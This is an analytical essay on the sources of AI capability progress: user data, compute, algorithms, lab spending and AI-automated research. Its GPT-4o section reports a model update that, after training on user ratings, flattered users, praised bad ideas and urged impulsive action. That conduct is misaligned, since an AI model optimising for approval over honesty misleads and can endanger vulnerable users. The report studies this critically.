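GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new model for Copilot, a similar product, had a 12 percent higher acceptance rate and that users accepted and kept 20 percent more characters. Kept characters are the better measure of usefulness, because a model can't increase them just by making fewer suggestions. For another Copilot feature, GitHub designed an automatic grader to judge suggested edits, so that it could train on far more code than it had labels for. A good grader can therefore partly replace users' reactions, even in a product with millions of users.

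### Cursor's data and SpaceX's computers

In July 2026 Cursor and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4.5, a much larger test of what user data can do. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* states that the training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor that recorded how programmers worked and how AI agents interacted with software.

The two companies also trained the model on difficult tasks whose solutions could be checked automatically. Engineers specified each problem and how to verify a solution, and large groups of AI agents then built and tested the training environments. Cursor estimates that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. Cursor does not report separately how much the user data contributed, so Grok 4.5 fits the interaction account and technical push equally well. Its score on Cursor's own coding test is also hard to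 interpret, because the training data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's code.

With all this data, SpaceXAI claimed to beat some OpenAI and Anthropic models but not their largest and latest ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That is a respectable result for a lab that was catching up, but one would expect a better result if coding data from users were the main limit on AI models.

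SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). The price could reflect the value of Cursor's data, but SpaceX also bought its customers, revenue and staff. Cursor (2026) said in its announcement that the main benefit was computing power, and that it expected SpaceX's chips to let it build stronger models. Cursor already had one of the fastest known user feedback loops, but apparently still lacked computing power.

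### Which conversations companies train on

A company can have far more users than it gets training data from. Under their terms in late 2025, OpenAI and Google trained on consumers' conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini unless people changed a setting, but by default did not train on business customers' data. Meta also trained on people's conversations with its AI assistant, and American users had no general way to opt out.

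These rules exclude some of the most useful data. A company that pays for hundreds of programmers to use an AI agent produces long records of skilled work, with a clear sign of success when the software runs. Such companies are also the customers most likely to insist that nobody trains on their code.

Until August 2025, Anthropic generally did not train on consumers' conversations without their explicit permission. It then began asking users to choose, with permission on by default, and said the data would help improve coding, analysis and reasoning. Its terms continued to exempt business customers.

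Anthropic's models were already among the best at programming before this change. Its experience is close to a test of how a laboratory performs with customers but without most of their data, and it suggests that a laboratory can reach the frontier without training on ordinary users' conversations. However, Anthropic could still learn from feedback that users chose to submit and from customers who told it what went wrong. Its decision to change the terms also suggests that it expected the extra data to help.

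Keeping excluded data out of training can be difficult. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes a concern at Cursor in the summer of 2026, while Cursor and SpaceX were jointly developing a personal AI agent.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case of user ratings changing a leading model is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released and withdrew within days. In the year after GPT-4o launched, OpenAI released five major updates focused on its personality and helpfulness.

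*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how OpenAI chose the model for its April update. Engineers made many versions with slightly different training recipes. OpenAI kept a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then tested them with some users. People preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it every day.

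OpenAI had also changed the training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the chatbot's memory, and used more recent data. Each change looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the model's flattery. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs ratings as something the company normally used and attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. How heavily OpenAI weighted the ratings may have mattered more than whether it used them.

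The staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and thought it felt off because it prolonged conversations and praised users too much. But OpenAI did not require models to pass a test for flattery before release, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. HH had good test scores and users were enthusiastic, so the company released it on 24 and 25 April despite the misgivings of a few staff.

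Users complained immediately. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. It also encouraged users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Users' ratings and daily visits helped HH win, and their complaints helped get it removed within a weekend. The two kinds of feedback differed because a thumbs-up records how one answer felt at the time, and someone who enjoys a compliment may still not want a chatbot that calls every idea brilliant.

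Human judgement inside the company played an equally large part. Experienced testers noticed the problem, but managers overruled them and later reversed that decision. OpenAI then decided that problems with a model's personality could block its release even when A/B tests looked good. If it had followed that rule in April, the same user ratings would probably have led to a different chatbot.

The episode is strong evidence about how users affect the direction of model development, but weak evidence about how they affect its rate. HH had scored well on OpenAI's intelligence tests before any user compared it with the alternatives, so users were choosing among models that were all capable. The work to make GPT-4o better at science and coding was a separate part of training, and neither OpenAI nor the New York Times reports that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to it.

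OpenAI's next step also suggests that capability and personality had different causes. It restored a March version known as GG, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged was also too flattering. Going back further would have removed the flattery, but OpenAI did not want to lose the recent gains in mathematics, science and coding that came in the same model.

The consequences could be severe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. Not all of these cases were due to the April update, and OpenAI reversed most of that update's effects within days.

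Demand for a friendlier chatbot continued after HH. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, was less inclined to validate users, and some complained that it was cold. By October OpenAI was letting customers choose the chatbot's personality. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and set a goal of raising daily use by 5 percent by the end of the year. He also cited strong competitive pressure, so it is harder to separate the effects of user demand and rivalry in these later changes than in the April ratings.

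User protests had once saved GPT-4o from retirement, but in January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February. By then only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users still chose it daily, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people.

### What rivals would gain from Google's data

Search engines have learned from their users for much longer than chatbots have. If people searching for a phrase keep skipping the first result and clicking on the third, the search engine can move the third one up. Economists have also measured this feedback loop better than any in AI.

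In August 2024 the American judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He found that Google received nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals together, and that it collected as much user data in 13 months as Microsoft's Bing would in more than 17 years. He also found that this volume helped Google improve its results, especially for unusual searches, which a smaller search engine receives too rarely to learn much from.

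The Justice Department wanted Google to share data with rivals for ten years, and in September 2025 Judge Mehta ordered it to share some. The economic argument for sharing is that default settings and data reinforce each other. *Pre-Analysis Plan* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) reports that people in the industry had complained to the British competition authority of a catch-22, in which measures to make users switch would not work well enough on their own.

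The same researchers then ran a field experiment, reported in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), with Americans who used search engines on desktop computers. They asked some Google users to choose a search engine, paid others to try Bing for two weeks, and changed the default to Bing for a third group.

Asking people to choose a search engine increased Bing's market share by only 1.1 percentage points. Among those who accepted payment to try Bing, 33 percent preferred to keep using it afterwards, and their opinion of its quality rose. Many people whose default search engine had been changed never switched back, which the researchers attribute partly to inattention. In their model of the market, correcting people's beliefs about quality and removing the obstacles to switching would raise Bing's share by 15 percentage points. A later version of the paper, from January 2026, estimates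 that removing such obstacles would double Bing's share.

Allcott and colleagues also used Microsoft's search records to estimate how much more relevant Bing's results would become with more data. They conclude that sharing Google's search and click records with Microsoft might have only a limited effect on market shares.

This is consistent with Mehta's finding that data improve search. Bing already has many users, so it may have reached the point where more data help only a little, whereas a small new company could gain much more. Even clearly better results won't bring in many users if people rarely try other search engines. The loop can thus be weak because extra data add little or because users don't notice the improvement, and only the first would limit capability.

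Search should be a favourable case for the loop, because each click gives quick feedback on one result and search engines constantly need new evidence about changing web pages. A chatbot gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and some of that knowledge, such as the solution to a mathematical problem, doesn't go out of date. But records of programmers working with AI agents contain much more information than clicks, since they show a task, many attempts and often whether the final program worked. The search evidence is a reason to doubt that the company with the most data will pull steadily ahead in AI, but we can't use it to estimate how much those records improve a model.

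### Training on a rival's outputs

DeepSeek picked up some answers from OpenAI's models by accident, through web pages, but a laboratory can also copy a rival deliberately. In distillation, a developer sends many requests to another company's model and trains its own model to give similar answers. If the other company spent years learning from its users how to explain a proof or when to ask a question, its model's answers reflect that, and the developer who copies them gets part of the benefit without collecting any user ratings.

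In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

The same problem arises legally with Cursor, which offers customers models from several laboratories and so can potentially see a programmer's request, a competitor's answer and whether the programmer kept the code. A laboratory that buys answers directly from a rival gets only the answers. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's access to its models, with a proposed date of 12 November. IDC (2026), a market research company, points out that rival models' outputs could be valuable training data for Grok, and that suppliers increasingly treat control over their models' outputs as part of how they compete.

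Distillation makes it harder for any company to keep the benefits of its user data to itself, which weakens one of the conditions for a lasting lead. It helps laboratories that are behind more than those in front, since a model must exist before anyone can copy it. It can therefore narrow the gap between laboratories without improving the best model.

A laboratory that copies a rival model's answers also does not see what the rival's customers asked for, which answers they rejected, or where the model failed without anyone complaining. It has to invent suitable requests, and it may copy mistakes along with good answers.

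### Laboratories with many users and with few

The laboratories with the most users do not usually have the best models, as they should if users were the main source of capability. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Meta claimed a billion monthly users for its AI assistant in May 2025. Claude's consumer service had tens of millions of monthly users, by outside estimates.

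Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, was well behind the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on a general index of AI capability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Two leading open models from China, GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, scored 45 and 44. Moonshot has a much smaller audience than Meta or OpenAI.

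DeepSeek's chatbot became widely popular only after the company released R1 in January 2025, so the users who arrived then could not have helped to train that model. In this case, the model's capability attracted the users. The same probably happens to some extent at every laboratory, so even a strong correlation between users and capability would not show that having more users makes a model more capable.

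The comparison between laboratories has other weaknesses. A billion people who occasionally ask an assistant inside Instagram for a recipe may produce less useful data than a million programmers who work with an agent all day. Anthropic is particularly popular with programmers, so the size of its consumer audience understates its relevant use. Laboratories also differ in computing power, staff and which data their terms allow them to use, and some may have trained on others' outputs. There are too few laboratories to adjust for all of these differences statistically.

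The comparison rules out a simple version of the loop, in which the total number of users determines the quality of the model. A modest number of skilled users may still matter a great deal, and Cursor is the best evidence for this. Its Composer 2.5 came close to the leading agents on a coding index at a much lower price. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that a task cost $0.44 on average with a fast version of Composer 2.5, compared with $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting.

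But Cursor built the previous model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, and trained it further on a large amount of code. Composer's success shows that a company with good data and a free model to build on can get near the frontier in one field. To show how much its users contributed, Cursor would have to train the same model without their data and publish both results.

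### Research mathematics

Comparing a model's abilities with one another avoids some of these problems, because the same laboratory supplies the computing power and staff for all of them. Research mathematics is a useful case because it has few paying users.

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematical problems, and its fourth tier contains the hardest, which are at the level of professional research. When Epoch introduced that tier in July 2025, the best AI model solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent of a corrected set of 43, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

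The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch found errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath problems, so some early models may have lost points for correct answers. These errors could not explain much of the increase, because even if every flawed problem had been impossible to get right, a score of 5 percent on the whole set would be equivalent to about 9 percent on the rest. A better reason for caution about the exact score is that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems.

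An increase this large in 14 months is hard to explain if progress depends on users rating or buying the ability in question. Technical push, rivalry for prestige or researchers' own interest in mathematics could still explain it.

Part of the gain could still have come indirectly from users. Their feedback may have improved the model's programming, and learning to plan and correct a long programming task may help a model with a long proof. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the gains in the published experiments and at Cursor were small, though neither involved a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra.

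No one has a measure of how good chatbots are as company, so we can't say whether they have improved at that faster or slower than at mathematics. The nearest evidence is the history of GPT-4o, during which ChatGPT became warmer, then colder, then warmer again for users who asked. ChatGPT got better at mathematics throughout, and subscribers who mostly wanted help with other things paid for part of that improvement.

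## Where capability gains come from: computing power, algorithms, data and money

Subscription revenue can improve a model's mathematical ability by paying for chips and salaries. Economists use growth accounting to estimate how much such inputs contribute. For a national economy, they divide growth between more workers, more machines and better methods. For AI, researchers divide progress between more computing power and better ways of using it. These estimates cover only the immediate inputs to progress. Explaining why anyone paid for those inputs requires knowing who supplied the money and what they expected in return.

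### Effective compute

Researchers combine the two inputs in one quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the amount of calculation a developer uses to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a better method reaches the same performance with less calculation. Effective compute combines the two. In an example from METR (2025), a new model uses twice as much physical compute as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, so effective compute quadruples.

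Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add up, which makes it possible to calculate shares. Suppose training compute grows 5 times a year and efficiency improves 3 times. Effective compute then grows 15 times a year, and the share that comes from physical compute is

ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln 3) = 1.61 / 2.71 = 59 percent

If efficiency improves sixfold each year instead, compute's share falls to 47 percent. So the efficiency estimate alone can determine whether compute contributes more or less than half.

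These figures don't measure how much of the progress each factor caused. They could be used to predict what happens when compute stops growing only if efficiency kept improving at the same rate anyway, and there is good reason to doubt that it would.

### How fast algorithms improve

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on tests of how well language models predict text. They estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given score about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to efficiency growing about 2.8-fold per year. They concluded that growth in compute had contributed even more to the models' improvement than better algorithms had.

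The table shows how much the answer depends on both growth rates.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute's share if training compute grows 5 times a year | Compute's share if it grows 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 73% | 61% |
| 2.8 times | 61% | 47% |
| 5.3 times | 49% | 36% |
| 6 times | 47% | 34% |

As METR points out, tests of text prediction miss gains from later stages of training, such as those that teach a model to reason. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used benchmark results instead, and its estimates of efficiency gains were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

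Prices are a poor guide to how fast algorithms improve, though they suggest a much faster rate. They reflect the cost of running a model, not of training one, and they can also fall because chips get cheaper or a rival starts a price war. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the price of a given level of performance may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level. It also cites a study in which the cost of solving problems fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics test and 3.23 on another.

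A more serious difficulty is that efficiency may depend on compute. Suppose a new training method halves the compute needed for small models but cuts it to a tenth for large ones. A laboratory that adopts the method and later builds a large model will record a further fivefold gain in efficiency, although nobody has discovered anything new. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many measured gains may be of this kind. The compute used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so progress that came with scale would look like steady progress over time. The measured rate also depends on which older method researchers use for comparison, and can range from close to zero to very high.

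If that is right, the usual calculation understates compute's contribution, and a freeze on the size of training runs would also slow efficiency gains.

### The capability trend

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4 scored 125.8 when it appeared in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by around 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. It rose 16 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, so progress at the public frontier sped up in 2024 and has been fairly steady since.

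Suppose, as a rough guide, that the index rises by the same amount each time effective compute doubles. With compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, efficiency would account for 41 percent of the rise, or about 6 points a year. Models would improve at that rate if training runs stopped growing and research continued as before, or more slowly if efficiency gains depend on scale.

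The index also has versions for particular fields. GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics with 170 but trails Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 to 167. Anthropic earns much of its money from companies that use Claude to write software, so its lead in that field fits the view that customers influence the direction of AI development. OpenAI's lead in mathematics doesn't have such an obvious commercial explanation.

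A high score does not guarantee that a model will be useful at work. In November 2026 Epoch tested six models, including the index's top two at the time, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch had changed the index's statistical method earlier that month, so comparisons with older scores need care.

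### How laboratories divide their computing power

Laboratories use chips to run experiments, train the models they release and serve customers. In 2024 OpenAI spent $3 billion on compute for training, $1 billion on compute for research and $1.8 billion on compute for serving customers, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. Training and research together made up about 70 percent of that spending. In 2025 OpenAI's split between research and development and serving customers was roughly even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic put about 60 percent into research and development that year, based on press figures compiled by Epoch AI of $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for serving customers.

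OpenAI's figure for 2025 is close to Gan's assumption that racing laboratories put half their compute into capability research. But Gan treats that share as a sign of how hard laboratories compete, and OpenAI's share fell in a year when Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion. OpenAI was hardly competing less, since it had more customers to serve and its research budget still grew from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion, by Epoch AI's estimate.

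The final training run takes a small part of research compute. At the Chinese developer MiniMax, the share was about 12 percent, excluding one family of models, and Epoch AI considers this similar to OpenAI's share. Much of the rest goes to experiments, including tests of new training methods. Physical compute therefore helps produce algorithmic efficiency, although growth accounting treats the two as separate inputs.

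GPT-5 shows that the size of the final training run can be misleading. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, but probably more to develop it once experiments are included. OpenAI had found better ways to train a model after pretraining and could have scaled them up further. Epoch thinks it didn't wait to do so probably because of market pressure. If so, competition brought the release forward and made the model weaker than it would have been a few months later.

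The leading laboratories differ in how much compute they have. Epoch measures it in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip.

| Laboratory | Compute in use, December 2025 (million H100 equivalents) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

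Anthropic had about a third less compute than OpenAI, yet their models have stayed close on the index. Meta had nearly as much compute as Anthropic, but its Llama 4 was well behind. Compute explains progress over several years much better than it explains which laboratory is ahead in a given month.

### What laboratories spend on people

Laboratories also pay people to rate answers and write training tasks. The published breakdowns don't list this spending separately, but Anthropic's accounts give an upper limit. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* reports that the company had operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. The remaining $5.3 billion had to cover this work as well as salaries, marketing, offices and everything else, so Anthropic spent less on it than on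 compute, and probably far less.

Human data still matters. DeepSeek's model became much better at following instructions after training that began with only a few thousand conversational examples. A small purchase of data can greatly change how a model behaves, so spending on human data is a poor measure of its influence on the direction of AI development.

Staff numbers have grown more slowly than compute. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* reports yearly growth of 2 times at OpenAI, 2.4 times at Anthropic and 1.4 times at Google DeepMind. By September 2026 Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, 170 percent more than a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

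Many researchers still think talent matters more than computing power. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers in universities and companies. They most often named talent as the reason their main projects succeeded, and most would spend extra money on talent first. They also abandoned projects more often for lack of data than for lack of computing power. Most expected computing power to matter as much or less for AI progress over the next decade, according to an AIhub interview with the survey team.

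The survey asked people about their own work, and few of them were training frontier models. Someone who needs eight chips for a university project may easily get them and still struggle to find a good engineer. The answers also date from before laboratories began spending tens of billions of dollars a year on compute. Chips do need skilled people, as the survey suggests, but we can't use its answers to estimate how much slower the frontier would have moved with half the compute.

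### Bigger budgets and cheaper chips

Growth in compute comes partly from cheaper chips, which count as technical push, and partly from bigger budgets.

OpenAI's figures show roughly how much of its growth in computing capacity came from higher spending. Its capacity quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while its spending on compute has been tripling each year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Higher spending therefore accounts for ln 3 / ln 4, or 79 percent, of the growth. Power use at OpenAI's data centres rose 9.5 times, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, while computing capacity rose 17 times. By that measure, too, about four fifths of the growth came from more hardware and one fifth from better hardware. The two estimates aren't fully independent, since Epoch used the power figures to estimate capacity.

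Combined with the earlier example, this suggests that bigger budgets account for about 47 percent of the growth in effective compute, cheaper chips for 12 percent and better algorithms for 41 percent. The exact figures are unreliable because they mix total compute with training compute. But cheaper chips alone can't explain recent progress, because with a constant budget OpenAI's compute would have grown by about a third a year instead of quadrupling.

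The division is also blurred because cheaper computing can lead people to spend more. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes usage rising faster than costs fall, so total spending keeps rising. If so, some of the growth in budgets would not have happened without improvements in chips and software.

The world's supply of AI compute will soon be another limit on how fast developers' spending can grow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. New AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If OpenAI started with 12.5 percent and kept quadrupling its compute each year while the world's supply grew 2.5 times a year, it would have about half of all AI compute by the end of 2028 and 82 percent by the end of 2029, leaving too little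 for other laboratories to grow at the same rate.

Growth in laboratories' compute will therefore have to slow before the end of the decade, unless chip production speeds up. When supply is fixed, a laboratory that outbids its rival gets chips the rival would have used. Competition then affects which laboratories make progress more than how much progress the industry makes in total.

### Present customers or the prospect of leading

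The rapid growth in budgets fits the demand effect if investment follows what users already pay for, and the rivalry effect if it follows the hope of beating other laboratories. In an intermediate case, a company invests because it expects many more customers. A monopolist with the same expectation would invest too.

Customers are paying more. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. In September, Axios put it near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion annualised, up from $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025.

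For most of this period, though, laboratories spent money before they earned it from customers. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost 201 percent of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Investors paid the difference, so revenue at the time could not have financed the expansion. A year later the figure had fallen to 55 percent, which means customers now cover Anthropic's computing costs, including much of its research.

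OpenAI depended more on outside money in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that between August and December its products earned about $6 billion and serving customers took $4 billion of compute. The remaining $2 billion would not have paid for the company's research compute over those months, let alone its staff. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's reported revenue for the whole year at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were still spending over $30 billion a year more than they earned, mostly on training, according to The Decoder.

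The large cloud companies have also spent ahead of demand. Axios reported in April 2026 that their capital spending would reach nearly $700 billion for the year. Tom's Hardware later put the total at about $725 billion for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone, 77 percent more than in 2025. In June Epoch projected that capital spending at those four companies and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. Axios also reported that even nearly $700 billion wasn't enough to meet demand for compute, so the companies may be building for customers who are already waiting as well as for those they hope to get.

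Anthropic has signed commitments worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is 13 times its annualised revenue, but Rijo reports that the payments run over about two decades, an average of about $45 billion a year. Anthropic was already spending close to $40 billion a year on compute. The contracts probably require higher payments in the early years, but they don't show that Anthropic is ignoring its revenue.

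Anthropic's customers also give it a reason to expect growth. A group of customers that spent $100 a year earlier now spends about $900. Even without competitors, a company with figures like these would order more chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as its test case for whether money will soon limit the growth of compute, and Epoch thinks this is unlikely.

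Other purchases are harder to explain without rivals. In the third quarter Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones. A monopolist could have made customers wait for cheaper capacity, but Anthropic's customers could have gone to OpenAI or Google. Anthropic's price cuts for new models and contractual discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million from one quarter to the next. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, suggests that competitors' lower prices may be the cause. Here rivalry increased Anthropic's costs and reduced its income, which left less money for research, at least for that quarter.

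Companies' statements to investors give some support to the rivalry effect. Tae Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes OpenAI presenting its compute as a lead over Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had previously accused some unnamed companies of taking too much risk with their spending. OpenAI's comparison would make little sense to investors who cared only about total demand, because they would want to know whether OpenAI had enough chips, not whether Anthropic had fewer.

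SpaceX, the parent company of SpaceXAI, rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, although both compete with it. If SpaceX cared mainly about being first, it would presumably keep the chips for its own use or leave them idle. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that Amazon and Google likewise invest in Anthropic, sell it compute and resell Claude while competing with the company. These companies seem willing to help a rival if its customers provide a good enough return.

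Overall, expected demand explains the spending in these accounts better than present use or a race for its own sake. Present revenue explains much of Anthropic's spending in 2026 but not the investment of earlier years. Rivalry is clearest in the premium paid for immediate capacity and in what OpenAI tells investors, but neither explains most of the spending. One weakness of this explanation is that expected demand for a laboratory's products depends on how it is expected to rank against its rivals. Investors who forecast $100 billion in revenue for a laboratory are assuming that a rival won't take its customers, and the accounts cannot show how much they would invest without that risk.

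### AI that does AI research

AI itself might also improve algorithms, which would increase capability even without larger budgets or more user feedback. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. Claude also wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Financial Express.

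OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set priorities, and the system needed human help on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully. Epoch found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

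All of this measures activity, which can grow much faster than progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the overall gain. If AI makes half the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

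The best evidence on progress itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. They used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which included unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

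METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and judged that AI was responsible for most of it. Employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. These estimates came from informal polls and interviews, and people are not good at judging how long a task would have taken without help. The 12-fold figure is still compatible with a near doubling of overall progress if AI speeds up only about half the work, as in the example above.

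Suppose compute was growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, and the index rises by the same amount with each doubling of effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency). For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast with compute growth unchanged, efficiency would have to improve about 34-fold a year. AI may have found better training methods at that rate, but a good part of the gain could also come from training models on tasks that resemble benchmarks.

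Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR was concerned the acceleration in Anthropic's AI development might apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and not to messier work. METR also thought that Anthropic's earlier progress might have looked slower than it was, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

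The public index shows a steadier pace because it leaves out unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see one jump and otherwise no change in the trend. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) He estimates the overall acceleration at roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5 times only six weeks before METR's report.

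Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. To meet it, the company must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and must have plausible grounds for attributing the change to AI (Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026)). Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, thinks it already has. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, was more cautious, writing that AI is speeding up research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

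Human researchers still direct the work at Anthropic, and METR found that most of the speed-up came from using AI as an assistant. The work goes faster because the AI writes code and runs experiments, tasks that people would otherwise have done themselves, and not because of the researchers' ratings and preferences. A laboratory with no outside users could benefit in the same way. This fits technical push better than the interaction account, although one could argue that it supports the latter because it is human-AI interaction in the everyday sense.

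Automated AI research would still need chips. AI systems that do research run on the same hardware that serves customers and trains new models, so a laboratory with a larger budget can run more of them. METR saw no significant bottleneck to further acceleration, though Anthropic removed the analysis of specific bottlenecks from the published version. If each improvement in AI speeds up the next, advances in the technology itself could drive progress more than either rivalry or user demand well before the end of 2029. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. That extrapolation assumes that experiments won't have to wait for chips, whose supply is growing only about 2.5 times a year.

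Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. This makes METR's conclusion hard to check. It also implies that Anthropic expects its rivals to be able to use what it has learned. If they can, the methods behind Anthropic's acceleration could speed up the whole industry once they spread.

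## Commercial rivalry: what laboratories did when a rival moved, and the reasons they gave

The leading laboratories are close in capability, and the lead changes often. Epoch AI measured how long each model stayed on top of its capabilities index. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. From then until June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and a model typically kept it for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead in that period, at 98 days.

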